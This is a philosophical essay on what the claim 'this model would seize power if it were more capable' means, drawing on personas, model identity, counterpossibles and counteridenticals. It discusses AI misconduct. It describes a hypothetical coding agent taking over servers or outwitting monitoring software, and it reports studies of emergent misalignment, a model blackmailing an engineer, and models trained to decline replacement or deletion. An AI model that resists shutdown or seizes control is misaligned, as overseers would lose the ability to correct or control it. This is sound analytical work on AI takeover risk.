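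A pattern can continue across several models, so a more capable model could presumably continue the same character. It would do so only if much the same beliefs and desires still predicted its behaviour. If the coding assistant wanted to finish the code and please its user, and the system that replaces it takes over the servers for its own ends, those desires don't predict what the new system does, so it is a different character.

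One of Keeling and Street's examples could help someone who makes the power claim. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, she as a ruthless queen and he as a subservient bard. Crediting the queen and the bard with desires helps us predict the game, but Keeling and Street deny that the characters have minds, because we can explain the game more simply and robustly by talking about the players. They reject the corresponding account of chatbots, on which a model with a mind plays a character without one. People who fear a hidden leaning toward power may have that account in mind, thinking that the friendly assistant is a role the model would drop once it was strong enough.

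Beckmann and Butlin look for personas inside the model. Part of their evidence is that narrow training can change a model's whole character. After researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave misaligned answers, including violent recommendations, to half of the evaluation questions. Versions trained on secure code gave none. Other researchers traced such changes to "persona vectors", directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to traits. Adding activity along one of these directions brings out the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a model tends to settle into one of a few stable regions, such as the helpful assistant or an "evil" persona, though they describe the evidence as partial.

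They develop two views from this. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance during which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from one persona to another contains two minds, one after the other. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a particular model that produce a persona's behaviour, so the same mind is present in every conversation where that model adopts that persona.

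The case of Phineas Gage is a good objection to dividing minds by persona. Gage was a responsible and well-liked railway worker until an iron rod went through his frontal lobe, after which he was impulsive and difficult. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but we usually think that one man lived through the accident. He also kept his memories, as a model does when its persona changes in the middle of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin count this as a real drawback of the instance-persona view. The model-persona view has the opposite problem, because it assigns conversations that share no memories to the same mind.

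Both views tie a mind to a given model, and Beckmann and Butlin don't discuss whether such a mind could survive further training. Even if it could, training that pushed the model out of the assistant persona and into the "evil" one would produce a new mind, not a corrupted version of the old one. So the power claim could be false of the assistant even if the developer's next training run were certain to produce a system that seizes power.

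We can also separate the character from whatever has it. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, notes that users recognise some text as typical of Claude, and compares this to hearing an unfamiliar guitar solo that sounds very like David Gilmour. The player may be an imitator, so recognising the style doesn't tell you who is playing. Similarly, another model or a human parodist could reproduce Claude's character, and a single continuing conversation could lose it. Loi stresses that nobody has yet shown that a stable character lies behind these judgments, and proposes blind tests on unfamiliar tasks, with the brand name and well-known phrases removed.

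If a much more capable successor passed such a test, it would have the same character but would not necessarily be the same individual. I suspect this would be only weak evidence about its other dispositions. Loi describes a way of conducting a conversation, including what the system picks out as important and how it handles disagreement. Two systems could share all of these traits and still differ in whether they would take control of the company's servers.

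### Lineages

People often use a name like "Claude" for a whole series of models, as when they say that Claude has become better at mathematics. Such a lineage could have been more capable just by including a more capable model. Some philosophers of biology similarly think of a species as one individual spread out over time. The two differently trained copies don't cause a problem here, because a lineage can branch.

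But a lineage acts only through its members. It might be true that a royal family would have invaded its neighbour if it had been stronger, because a later, more ambitious heir would have done it, even though the reigning king had no such wish. A later model's behaviour would tell us about the present model only to the extent that the later one inherits the present one's aims. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* warns about unpredictable propensities, which are a reason to doubt that it would inherit them.

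### Asking the model

Asking the model what it is wouldn't settle the matter, and Hao and Ho (2026) show why in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. They trained five variants of each of five models with publicly available weights (gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it), 25 variants in all. Each of a model's variants was trained to hold a different view of what "I" refers to. For each view, they used 1,200 short dialogues that stated only what "I" refers to, what counts as the same "I", and when it ends. A separate AI model checked that no dialogue expressed preferences, intentions or value judgments.

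Hao and Ho then put the variants into imaginary situations. In one, a maintainer proposes to replace the model's parameters and delete every copy of the old ones, and the model must approve or decline the proposal. In another, the model has built a much more capable successor in the same series and must choose whether to train it as its own continuation, as an individual that puts the model's instructions above the operator's, or as an individual that follows the operator. The table gives averages over the five models.

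| What "I" refers to | Rise in refusals to end that thing (percentage points) | Says an identical deployment is "me" | Accepts replacement by an identical deployment | Accepts replacement by an unrelated one | Makes its successor a continuation of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added view | n/a | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 4% |
| Weights | 45 | 70% | 74% | 18% | 11% |
| Running process | 52 | 0% | 11% | 5% | 10% |
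| Model family | 27 | 39% | 74% | 28% | 48% |
| Objective | 8 | 80% | 95% | 52% | 44% |
| Preferences | 24 | 83% | 84% | 13% | 43% |

The training did not make the variants more protective in general. In 14 of the 20 comparisons involving something a variant did not identify with, the variant became more willing to approve the change. But the variants were choosing between fixed options in hypothetical cases, and each came from a single training run. The baseline is also unreliable in places, because the untrained gpt-oss often refused to answer. It reached a decision in only 9 of its 64 responses to the question about replacing its parameters.

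Each of the five models could acquire any of the five views from 150 steps of training, and those views give conflicting answers about the same deployment. That is a good reason not to treat a model's answer as a discovery about what it is. Loi makes the same point about earlier experiments in which models adopted different boundaries for the self. Leonard Dung and Chris Register, whose proposal Beckmann and Butlin mention, give a model's attitudes a larger role. They propose individuating AI systems partly by their concern for their own welfare, if they have any. On that proposal, whether the more capable system is the same agent may depend on what the present model cares about, so we would need to know its values first.

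A model's view of itself could still influence whether it seizes power. A model that regards its successor as itself has a reason to want the successor to have power, and another model might lack that reason.

### Does being the same agent require having the same values?

*The Essential Moral Self* (2014), by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, describes five experiments on which parts of the mind people consider essential to who somebody is. Participants treated moral traits as more essential than any other mental faculty. Memory was fairly important too, especially memories of one's own life, while basic cognition and perception mattered about as little as purely physical traits. If the same judgments apply to AI, a model that became much more capable but kept its moral character would remain the same agent, and one that became ruthless might not.

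The experiments were about people, and "she isn't the same person" often isn't a claim about strict identity. Gage's friends didn't think he had died and been replaced by a stranger. But the findings suggest that the power claim is hard to pin down because either answer about values causes a problem.

Suppose that being the same agent requires having the same values. Then the more capable system counts as this model only if it still wants what the model wants now, so the model's present values largely determine what it would do. If the employee who could hack her company's payment system keeps the same desires and scruples, we only need to work out what she would choose with better odds. Some uncertainty remains, because greater ability can open up options that her present values don't clearly rank. But the claim is now mainly about the present model's values, and it leaves out any training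 that would change them, which may be the training the developer should worry about most.

Suppose that the same agent could have had different values. Then some courses of training would turn this model into one that seizes power, and others into one that never would. Even if the model would seize power after a particular course, this would tell us little about the model today. An honest accountant could have grown up to be a thief if her childhood had gone badly enough, but nobody would call her dishonest for that reason.

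I think we can solve this by holding a trait fixed without claiming that it is essential. Nixon could have become a farmer, but when we ask what he would have done if he had won in 1960, we imagine him as the politician he was. Similarly, this model could have had other values, but we can consider only situations in which it keeps its current ones. Lewis's ranking doesn't guarantee that it keeps them, so the speaker has to say so: "If this model were able to seize power, and still wanted what it wants now, it would." Then it matters much less whether the more capable system would strictly be the same agent. The speaker can ask what any system with these aims and greater abilities would do, as long as a system's abilities can grow that much while its aims stay the same.

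## If it could not be the same agent, does the claim say anything?

"This model" might refer to something that could not have been more capable than it is. A list of weights is one example, if a model's intrinsic capability depends only on the numbers in the list.

The result is much the same if the model is the function that its weights compute, meaning the complete pairing of possible inputs with outputs. Different lists of weights can compute the same function, since swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list but none of the outputs. But a more capable model would have to give a different output for at least one input, and that would make it a different function.

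On the capability reading, the power claim would then be a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true. On Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, every counterpossible is vacuously true, meaning that it is true whatever its consequent says, only because no possible world satisfies its antecedent. So "This model would seize power if it were more capable" and "This model would never seize power if it were more capable" are both true. A company could truthfully announce the second without telling the public anything about what to expect.

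### Does ability depend only on the weights?

One might reply that the same weights usually do better when the developer lets the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or runs it many times and keeps the best result. So the model could apparently have been more capable with the same weights.

How much this reply achieves depends on what counts as an ability. By the account at the beginning of this reference, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some way of prompting it and sampling its output. So a model that solves a problem only after long reasoning was able to solve it all along, and a developer who allows the extra reasoning does not add an ability. What a set of weights would produce under the best settings is a mathematical fact about those weights, so it could not have been otherwise.

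Someone might count as a model's abilities only what it can do as the company actually runs it. Running it better would then add ability, but in the way a new tool does, which is the equipment reading again. In an extreme case, a model that can reliably follow simple rules could in principle carry out any computation, given unlimited time and an outside memory that holds the right program. It could even run a far more capable AI, one tiny step at a time. But if a takeover followed, the takeover's aims would come from the program in the memory.

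The reply shows that "if it were able" need not be impossible, since a crash in the monitoring software would also make the model able. The antecedent is impossible only when the speaker means that the model itself is more capable, and identifies the model with something that could not have been more capable.

### The case that all counterpossibles are true

Vacuism is the view that every counterpossible is true. Its leading defender is the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, argues that the view follows from very modest assumptions and is no quirk of Lewis's or Stalnaker's theory. Let $|A|$ be the set of possible worlds where $A$ is true. Whether $C$ holds in worlds without $A$ should make no difference to "if $A$ were so, $C$ would be so", so the worlds where the conditional is true should depend only on $|A|$ and on the part of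 $|A|$ where $C$ also holds:

$$|A > C| = f(|A|,\ |A| \cap |C|).$$

If $A$ is impossible, $|A|$ is empty, and so is its overlap with $|C|$. The right-hand side is then $f(\varnothing, \varnothing)$ for every $C$, so all counterpossibles are true in exactly the same worlds. One of them, "if $A$ were so, $A$ would be so", is surely true in every world, so all of them are.

Mathematicians also seem to accept opposite conclusions from one impossible supposition, as in the proof that there is no largest prime. If $p$ were the largest prime, $p! + 1$ (the product of the whole numbers up to $p$, plus one) would be prime, because no prime up to $p$ divides it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than $p$. The proof works only if we accept both conditionals, and they conflict as directly as "it would seize power" and "it would never seize power".

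In Williamson's view, a vacuously true conditional can still be informative. "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true because the theorem is a necessary truth. Andrew Wiles could not have used this conditional to shorten his proof, since he would first have needed to know that it was true. But somebody who heard it from a trusted mathematician could infer that the theorem holds. By the same reasoning, a trusted speaker who says "If this model were more capable, 2 + 2 would be 5" conveys that the model could not have been more capable. If the power claim is only vacuously true, it supports no stronger conclusion than that.

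Many counterpossibles sound plainly false, which is a problem for vacuists. Daniel Nolan's well-known 1997 example concerns Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compass, which is impossible. It sounds true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have.

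Williamson thinks that a rule of thumb misleads us here:

$$\text{If you accept one of } A > C \text{ and } A > \neg C, \text{ reject the other.}$$

We imagine Hobbes secretly squaring the circle at his desk, see no way for the children to have heard of it, and accept that they would not have cared. Then we reject the claim that they would have cared, without asking whether Hobbes could have squared the circle. Rejecting a conditional once we have accepted its opposite works whenever the antecedent is possible, as most antecedents are in practice. When an impossible antecedent leads to both $C$ and $\neg C$, we accept whichever we reach first and reject the other.

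"Every unicorn is hornless" sounds false in a similar way, but modern logic counts it as true because there are no unicorns. Vacuists think we should learn to distrust both reactions.

This account is uncomfortable for anyone who argues about the power claim. Someone who has just read about a model blackmailing an engineer will probably imagine a stronger version that takes over, while someone who uses the same model to plan holidays may imagine a stronger version that is just as helpful. If Williamson is right and the antecedent is impossible, they disagree because each thought of a different outcome first.

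### Adding impossible worlds

Nolan and other nonvacuists hold that some counterpossibles really are false. Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, point out that the proposed rule doesn't fit all of our judgments. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both seem true, though by the rule we should reject one of them. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and the version with "not Tuesday" both seem false, which the rule can't explain, because under it we reject a conditional only after accepting its opposite.

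Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, notes that Williamson lets our better judgment override the rule, which accounts for the first pair but makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against him. Williamson also describes a broader procedure, in which we suppose the antecedent, judge the consequent, and give the whole conditional the same verdict. That could explain why nobody accepts either Tuesday sentence, though perhaps not why people would call both of them false.

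Nonvacuists usually keep the idea of closest worlds and add impossible worlds, complete ways that things could not have been. In the version that Berto and colleagues give, $W$ is the set of all worlds and $P$ is the set of possible ones. For each antecedent $A$, a relation $R_A$ connects a world to those that are like it except that $A$ holds. Then

$$A > C \text{ is true at } w \text{ just when } C \text{ is true at every } w' \text{ with } w R_A w'.$$

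At possible worlds, "and", "or" and "not" work as usual. At an impossible world, the theory stipulates which sentences are true, and they needn't fit together logically. Suppose $R_A$ connects the actual world to a single impossible world, where this very list of weights is more capable and the model leaves the company's servers alone. Then "it would seize power" is false and "it would leave the servers alone" is true, so the two claims are no longer automatically true together.

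Both conditionals ought to be true in the proof about primes. Berto and colleagues account for this by saying that context determines what we hold fixed. In a proof, everyone holds ordinary arithmetic fixed, and both conditionals follow. If we were discussing whether the numbers might run out, we would drop the assumption that every number has a successor.

They say the same about a pupil who answers 11 when asked for 5 + 7. If the pupil then says, "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum right," that sounds false. Williamson replies that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more such steps would make 0 equal to 1, so a pupil with no right answers would have one. His argument keeps the ordinary rule for subtracting one from each side, but there is little reason to keep that rule while supposing that the sums are different.

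Williamson objects that context normally shifts much more easily than this. People easily switch between imagining Caesar in Korea with catapults and with the atom bomb, but they find it very hard to hear the conditionals about primes as false in any context. This objection seems fair, and Kocurek thinks neither side yet has a complete account of such proofs.

Nonvacuism also makes truth depend surprisingly heavily on wording. Berto and colleagues accept "If the Morning Star were not the Evening Star, modern astronomy would be badly mistaken." They reject the same sentence with "the Morning Star" in both places, although both names refer to Venus, because the mistake would then be in logic rather than astronomy. Similarly, "If this model were more capable, it would seize power" could differ in truth value from "If this list of numbers were more capable, it would seize power", even if the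 model is the list. Williamson finds this implausible for a sentence about the thing itself rather than about how we describe it.

### Possible worlds first

Many nonvacuists accept what Nolan called the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, on which any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. In symbols, if $A$ holds at some world in $P$, the set of possible worlds, then $R_A$ never relates a possible world to an impossible one. So when an antecedent is possible, impossible worlds don't affect whether the conditional is true, and the usual logic of counterfactuals applies.

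The rule has an awkward consequence for the power claim. The antecedent "this model is able to seize power" is true in some possible worlds, such as those where the monitoring software crashes. Under the rule, the unqualified claim is therefore about opportunity, and it excludes the impossible worlds where the same weights are more capable. To include those worlds, a speaker has to write the impossibility into the antecedent, for example with "if this model were able to seize power through its own greater capability".

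Some nonvacuists reject the rule, and one of their examples closely resembles the power claim. Kocurek attributes it to David Vander Laan. A student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. Assume that the axioms are consistent. The sentence "If this program were to print 'Contradiction!', the axioms would be consistent" sounds false. But the rule makes it true, because a hardware fault could cause the program to print the word, and the axioms are consistent in every possible world where it does. We hear the sentence as false because we hold fixed that the computer works properly, so we consider an impossible world where the search really succeeds.

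A researcher might say "If this model could outwit the monitoring software, it would" while holding fixed that the software works as it does now. If she also thinks that the model is its weights, she has chosen an impossible world, where the same weights are cleverer, over possible worlds where the software has a fault.

### Choosing among impossible worlds

Even without the rule, we still have to specify which impossible world is closest. This list of weights is highly capable in many impossible worlds, ruthless in some and gentle in others, and the semantics allows $R_A$ to select either kind.

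Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno propose that an impossible world is closer the fewer sentences it contains that conflict with the background facts we hold fixed. If two worlds tie, the closer one is the one that preserves more of the implications a speaker could recognise by reasoning alone. Williamson doubts that counting can work when each world may contain infinitely many sentences. Even if it could, the measure would help here only if the model's present aims were already among the facts held fixed. Otherwise, a world where the model is ruthless and one where it is gentle could be equally close.

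According to Kocurek, nonvacuists still have to explain how to rank impossible worlds and how anyone could know what would be true in them. The second problem is severe because many nonvacuists hold that every impossible proposition is true in some impossible world.

### Where impossible suppositions do real work

People in some fields seem to use counterpossibles successfully. Matthias Jenny argued in 2018 that the theory of computation depends on them. A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance of it correctly. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop (the halting problem), whether a formula of first-order logic is valid, or which statements of arithmetic are true. These are mathematical facts, so such algorithms could not have existed.

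Theorists nevertheless want to know which undecidable problems would be solvable if another were, and Jenny treats this as a question about counterfactuals. If validity were decidable, the halting problem would be too. But it is false that if validity were decidable, arithmetical truth would be. If all such conditionals were vacuously true, every undecidable problem would reduce to every other, and an important part of the subject would be lost.

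Dohrn, in *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, thinks that Jenny's examples show less than Jenny claims. Theorists need a good argument from the antecedent to the consequent that ignores whether the antecedent is possible. There is one for the halting problem, because a known procedure turns answers about validity into answers about halting, but no such procedure exists for arithmetical truth. On Dohrn's view, our sense that the conditional about halting is true and the one about arithmetical truth is false can guide research, even if strictly speaking both are true. The formal theory also has a substitute, the "oracle" machine, an idealised computer that already stores the answers to one problem. You can ask what such a machine could work out without supposing anything impossible.

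Whoever is right about the semantics, it is clear what adding an oracle changes. One set of answers becomes available, and the rest of mathematics stays the same. Nobody has a comparable account of what would change, and what would not, if a list of weights were more capable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory raises a similar question about algorithms. Under this theory, an agent should choose as though it were settling the output of its decision algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs. Suppose you play a game once against an exact copy of yourself, and each player can either keep $1 or give the other player $3. You should give, because you both get $3 if your shared algorithm outputs "give" and $1 if it outputs "keep".

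But what an algorithm outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact, so at least one of those two suppositions is impossible. If vacuism is correct and we read the conditionals literally, it is also true that the impossible option would get you a million dollars, so the comparison is useless. Yudkowsky and Soares instead suppose that the output is different and work out what depends on it. This is easy with an exact copy, but they acknowledged having no general account of which other mathematical facts should change too.

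Even a complete account of that kind wouldn't settle the power claim. The decision theorist supposes that the algorithm gives a certain output and asks what would follow. In the power claim, we suppose only that the algorithm is more capable in general, and its output is what we are trying to find out.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people judge such sentences. For *Counterpossibles in Science*, McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2023) gave 86 biologists two counterfactuals based on a well-known biological model, each with an antecedent that many philosophers would call impossible. The biologists consistently judged one true and the other false. These judgments had no detectable relationship with whether they thought the antecedent was possible.

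That is evidence against the idea that scientists treat all counterpossibles as true. It is weaker evidence that vacuism is wrong, because Williamson's account also predicts that people will ignore whether the antecedent is possible. It does suggest that most readers will take the power claim as a substantive statement about the model, whatever they think a model is.

### Readings on which the antecedent is possible

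Some philosophers think that a counterpossible is substantive only when read in a special way. Barbara Vetter proposes reading it as a claim about what follows from our evidence. Kocurek illustrates this kind of reading with a detective who has narrowed the suspects to Jones and Smith and then shows that Jones did it. She can explain why she questioned Smith by saying "If it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith", even though Smith was abroad and could not have done it.

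This reading suits an evaluator who hasn't yet found out what a model can do. If the model is its weights, then whether it can outwit the monitor could not have been otherwise, but she doesn't know whether it can. She can sensibly ask what to expect if it turns out to have the ability. Once she is sure that it doesn't, the question no longer applies, so this reading doesn't help with a model that everyone agrees lacks the ability.

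Kocurek and Jerzak argue in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* that a conditional with a logically impossible antecedent is substantive only if the antecedent changes what some of the words mean, and they suggest extending this to other counterpossibles. Kocurek's survey illustrates such a change with "If Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would also be planets", which is true if we imagine astronomers using a broader definition of "planet" and false if we imagine a much bigger Pluto. In the same way, "this model" might shift to mean whatever system the company would have been running as its coding agent. That system could certainly have been more capable, but it could also have had any aims at all, unless the speaker says otherwise.

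On the capability reading, the power claim is a counterpossible if the model is its weights, the function they compute, or a single run that could not have continued on other weights, but not if the model is a thread, a lineage, or an agent that began with its training and could have trained for longer. For people who hold one of the first three views, nonvacuism has the advantage of allowing the claim to be false. But it gives the claim a definite truth value only once the speaker has said what carries over from the present model to the more capable one. A speaker who can specify this no longer needs the impossible antecedent. She can say instead, "If the developer built a more capable system with this model's aims, that system would seize power." This is strictly a claim about another system, but its antecedent is presumably possible, so vacuists and nonvacuists can evaluate it in the same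 way, and evidence can count for or against it.

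## What does "if I were you" show about keeping some traits and changing others?

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine published two counterfactuals about what Julius Caesar would have done if he had been in command in the Korean War. In one he would have used the atom bomb, and in the other he would have used catapults. Either can sound right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the atom bomb seems natural when people are discussing Caesar's brutality, and the catapults may sound better when they are discussing his choice of weapons.

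We can conclude that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if we keep his ruthlessness and give him a modern general's arsenal, or that he would have used catapults if we keep his knowledge of weapons. Lewis (1979) thought either could be right to say, depending on the context. Similarly, when we ask what an AI model would do if it were more capable, we have to decide which of its other traits to keep.

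People make this kind of choice very easily when they say "if I were you", which mixes the traits of two people.

### The puzzle about "if I were you"

A counteridentical is a counterfactual whose antecedent identifies two different things, such as "If I were you, I would bet on that horse." If Kripke was right about identity, two people could not have been one person, so the antecedent is impossible. Stalnaker's and Lewis's truth conditions then make the sentence vacuously true, along with "If I were you, I would not bet on that horse." Yet people often give advice in this form, and listeners don't take the two sentences to be equally good advice.

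Kocurek's *Counteridenticals* collects evidence of other odd behavior in these sentences. For example, swapping the two people can change the meaning, even though if Alice is Beth, then Beth is Alice. Suppose Alpha, an expert rider, is about to race against Beta, a novice with an excellent horse called Carrot. Beta tells Alpha to bet on Carrot, and Alpha replies, "If you were me, I would." She means she would bet on Carrot if Beta rode as well as Alpha does. "If I were you, I would" would instead mean roughly that Beta should place the bet.

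Pronouns raise another problem. Suppose Alice is running for mayor and says to Beth, "If I were you, I would vote for me." She is asking for Beth's vote. If she says "If I were you, I would vote for myself", she is telling Beth to vote for Beth. On the usual view, "me" and "myself" both refer to Alice here, so the two sentences should mean the same.

Beliefs about identity follow a similar pattern. In one of Kocurek's examples, three women at a masked ball swap masks while Biron is out of the room, so that Katherine wears Rosaline's mask and Rosaline wears Maria's. When Biron returns, he believes that Katherine is Rosaline and that Rosaline is Maria. He doesn't believe that Katherine is Maria, although he is a perfect logician and identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C).

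### Why simpler explanations fall short

Denial counts against the view that "If I were you, I would bet on that horse" is only trivially true and that listeners infer a more useful message from it, such as "You should bet on that horse." Listeners do something similar with "If you lose, you lose", which can convey "Stop worrying." But messages of this kind usually disappear when we deny the sentence. "It is not the case that if you lose, you lose" sounds wrong, while denying the remark about the horse makes sense. Kocurek also considers treating the sentences as metaphors, like Romeo's "Juliet is the sun", but that doesn't fit Biron, who has really mistaken one woman for another.

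On one account, "were you" only describes the speaker, so "if I were you" means "if I were in your position". Kocurek regards this account as a good fallback, though it has two problems. First, descriptions normally combine with other descriptions, as in "She is ambitious, driven, and the mayor of Oakland", but nobody would say "If I were rich, clever, and you, I would bet on that horse." Second, "If I were you, I would not be in your position" makes sense, but the paraphrase turns it into a contradiction, "If I were in your position, I would not be in your position."

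Impossible worlds would allow some counteridenticals to be false. However, many nonvacuists think that ordinary logic still holds under most impossible suppositions. If so, "If I were you, you would be me" should be true, but it generally sounds false. A nonvacuist can make an exception for identity, but Kocurek objects that such a flexible account can fit almost any observation without explaining it. The account also gives no obvious reason why "vote for me" and "vote for myself" should differ.

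### Your predicament and my ideas

Kocurek's own account develops a suggestion that Lewis made in a single paragraph in 1973. Lewis thought that each thing exists in only one possible world. On his view, "Alice could have been tall" is true because she has a tall counterpart in some possible world. People can resemble each other in many respects, so who counts as Alice's counterpart depends on the purpose. She can also have two counterparts in the same world, or share one with someone else.

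On this view, "if I were you" is about worlds where you and I share a counterpart. Lewis wanted this counterpart to be "in your predicament with my ideas, not the other way around". They are your counterpart because they are in your predicament, and mine because they have my ideas.

An example from Kauf's *Counteridenticals and dream reports* shows how combining two people's traits can be useful. Ann likes a blue dress but can't afford it, and Bea can afford it but prefers a red one. Ann says to Bea, "If I were you, I'd buy the blue dress." Neither woman would buy it, but someone with Ann's taste and Bea's money would. A claim about an AI model can combine traits in the same way. Today's model doesn't seize power because it can't, and its more capable successor might not want to, but a system with the current model's aims and the successor's abilities might do it.

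To find out which respects matter, Kocurek proposes the Qualifier Test. You go through the sentence and add a phrase such as "with my beliefs" or "as a voter" to each name or pronoun, choosing whatever suits the context. Alice's request to Beth becomes "If I (with my preferences) were you (as a voter), I (with my preferences) would vote for me (as a candidate)." You then give each different phrase its own number:

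$$(\text{I}_1 = \text{you}_2) > \text{VoteFor}(\text{I}_1, \text{I}_3)$$

The number 1 stands for similarity in preferences, 2 for similarity as a voter and 3 for similarity as a candidate. The formula is true if, in all the closest worlds where somebody is both Alice's counterpart in preferences and Beth's counterpart as a voter, that person votes for Alice's counterpart as a candidate. The voter and the candidate are normally different people.

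Kocurek adds a rule that a word like "myself" normally takes the same number as the word it refers back to. "If I were you, I would vote for myself" is then

$$(\text{I}_1 = \text{you}_2) > \text{VoteFor}(\text{I}_1, \text{I}_1),$$

which describes somebody voting for herself. The numbers also explain why "If I am you, I will bet on that horse" usually sounds wrong. When we talk about how things actually are, everything is its own counterpart in every respect, because nothing resembles a thing as closely as the thing itself does. So the numbers make no difference there, and both speakers know that "I am you" is false.

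As a result, Kocurek has to give up the necessity of identity. Aristotle is still necessarily identical to himself, because the two mentions of Aristotle take the same number. But "Aristotle might not have been Aristotle" can be literally true when the two mentions take different numbers. Kripke thought that people who say such things only mean that Aristotle might have been a different kind of person.

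### Kauf's account from dreams

Kauf accepts the mixing of traits but denies that "if I were you" identifies one person with another. Kauf models this account on how people report dreams. In the linguist George Lakoff's example, a man says, "I dreamt I was Brigitte Bardot and I kissed me." The person he is in the dream kisses the person he actually is.

Kauf suggests that "if" works here rather like "imagine". When Ann says "If I were you", she imagines a stand-in for herself. The words "were you" give the stand-in Bea's relevant traits, such as her bank balance, but the stand-in otherwise resembles Ann. The sentence is true if the stand-in buys the blue dress in all the worlds Ann imagines. Only the person named after "were" is treated as a set of traits, so the order of "I" and "you" matters.

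Kauf finds that counteridenticals, like dream reports, lack one of the readings their pronouns would seem to allow. If a woman says "If I were you, I'd encourage my son to play with my daughter", each "my" could refer to the actual speaker or to her stand-in. English speakers seem to accept three of the four combinations, but not the one with the actual speaker's son and the stand-in's daughter. Linguists had already explained a similar gap in dream reports by a constraint on how pronouns move, and Kauf's account can use the same explanation.

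Kocurek's test with "rich, clever, and you" looks like a problem for Kauf, since a set of traits ought to combine with other descriptions. For the power claim, though, it matters more that Kauf and Kocurek both think an "if I were you" sentence is about somebody with a mixture of traits, and that the mixture depends on context.

Emphasis can change the mixture too. In another of Kauf's examples, a friend who is afraid of heights is invited to go skydiving, and you love heights. You can tell her, "If *I* were you, I would go," and then add, "If I were *you*, I probably wouldn't." The stand-in keeps your love of heights in the first remark and takes on her fear in the second. Both remarks can be true, even though their antecedents use the same words.

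### A sentence with no identity in it

Deigan argues in *Counterfactual Double Lives* that the same effect occurs in sentences that don't say one thing is another, such as "If I were a police officer, I would arrest me." If so, it could also occur in the power claim, which doesn't say this either. The officer and the person under arrest are two people, so they can't both be identical to the speaker, just as two differently trained copies of a model can't both be identical to the original. At least one of them must be something else, such as a counterpart of the speaker.

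The sentence still makes sense if the speaker adds that she has nobody in mind and that, for all she knows, there are no police officers left. This rules out a critic's possible reply that she means a particular officer, and that the sentence is really "If I were that officer, I would arrest me." The sentence's antecedent is also possible, so vacuism doesn't apply to it.

Another critic might say that "me" is short for a description. Somebody can point at Pope Francis and say "He is usually an Italian", meaning that popes usually are. That reading disappears if the speaker adds a name and says "He, Pope Francis, is usually an Italian." But Deigan observes that "I would arrest me, Mike Deigan" still describes one person arresting another.

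We can say similar things about an AI model. "If this model were a security auditor, it would report this model" makes sense if the model is a coding agent with high standards and a poor record. "It" refers to a system with the agent's standards and an auditor's job, and the second "this model" refers to a system with the agent's record. The sentence doesn't mean that the agent is identical to anything else.

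So when somebody says "If this model were able to seize power, it would", the word "it" may refer to a counterpart that the speaker has picked out because it resembles the model in some respects and not others. This claim is less explicit than "if I were you" about which traits change. In the dress example, we know that the money comes from Bea, but in the power claim no second individual supplies the new abilities, so we can't tell from the sentence which other traits come with them.

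### Two versions of the power claim

By adding phrases in the way that Kocurek suggests, we can write out the power claim with a counterpart chosen for its aims:

"If this model, with its present aims, were able to seize power, it would, with those aims, seize power."

We can also write it with a counterpart chosen for its training history:

"If this model, as the product of this course of training, were able to seize power, it would, as the product of that training, seize power."

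Let $m$ be the model, and let 1 stand for sameness of aims and 2 for sameness of training history. The two versions are

$$\text{Able}(m_1) > \text{Seize}(m_1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Able}(m_2) > \text{Seize}(m_2).$$

For the same-aims version, we look at the closest worlds where a system with the model's present aims, including its scruples and attitudes to risk, can seize power. For the same-history version, we look at the closest worlds where a system that began in the same training run as the model, and then continued under the developer's methods, can seize power.

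Suppose the coding agent weighs its options with the same numbers as the employee who could hack her company's payment system, including her mild scruples about how she would get the prize ($I = 4$). If its aims stay the same, it takes over the servers once greater ability raises its chance of success to 0.95, just as she steals, so the same-aims version is true. But suppose the developer's further training would also teach it to mind deception much more, raising $I$ to 9.5. Then $p(A - I) - (1 - p)F$ is only 0.075, less than the value of 1 for carrying on as normal. The more capable system leaves the servers alone, so the same-history version is false.

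The verdicts swap if the present model has the strong scruples and further training would weaken them because the developer rewards results too heavily. With $I = 9.5$, the model would not take over even if it could, but it would after training lowered $I$ to 4.

| | Further training would strengthen weak scruples | Further training would weaken strong scruples |
|---|---|---|
| Same aims | True | False |
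| Same training history | False | True |

These numbers are made up, and whether training can leave a model's aims unchanged is a separate question. But someone who treats the versions as interchangeable can reach an unsupported conclusion from true premises. Suppose a few more months of training would make the model able to seize power, and any able system with the model's present aims would do so. It doesn't follow that the model would seize power after that training. The first premise is about a system with the model's history and the second is about systems with its present aims, which the extra training may change.

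A training history can also lead to more than one system, as with the earlier pair of copies, one trained to be honest and the other to win at any cost. If both become able to seize power, then on Lewis's 1973 theory, as Kocurek reconstructs it, the power claim is true only if both seize it.

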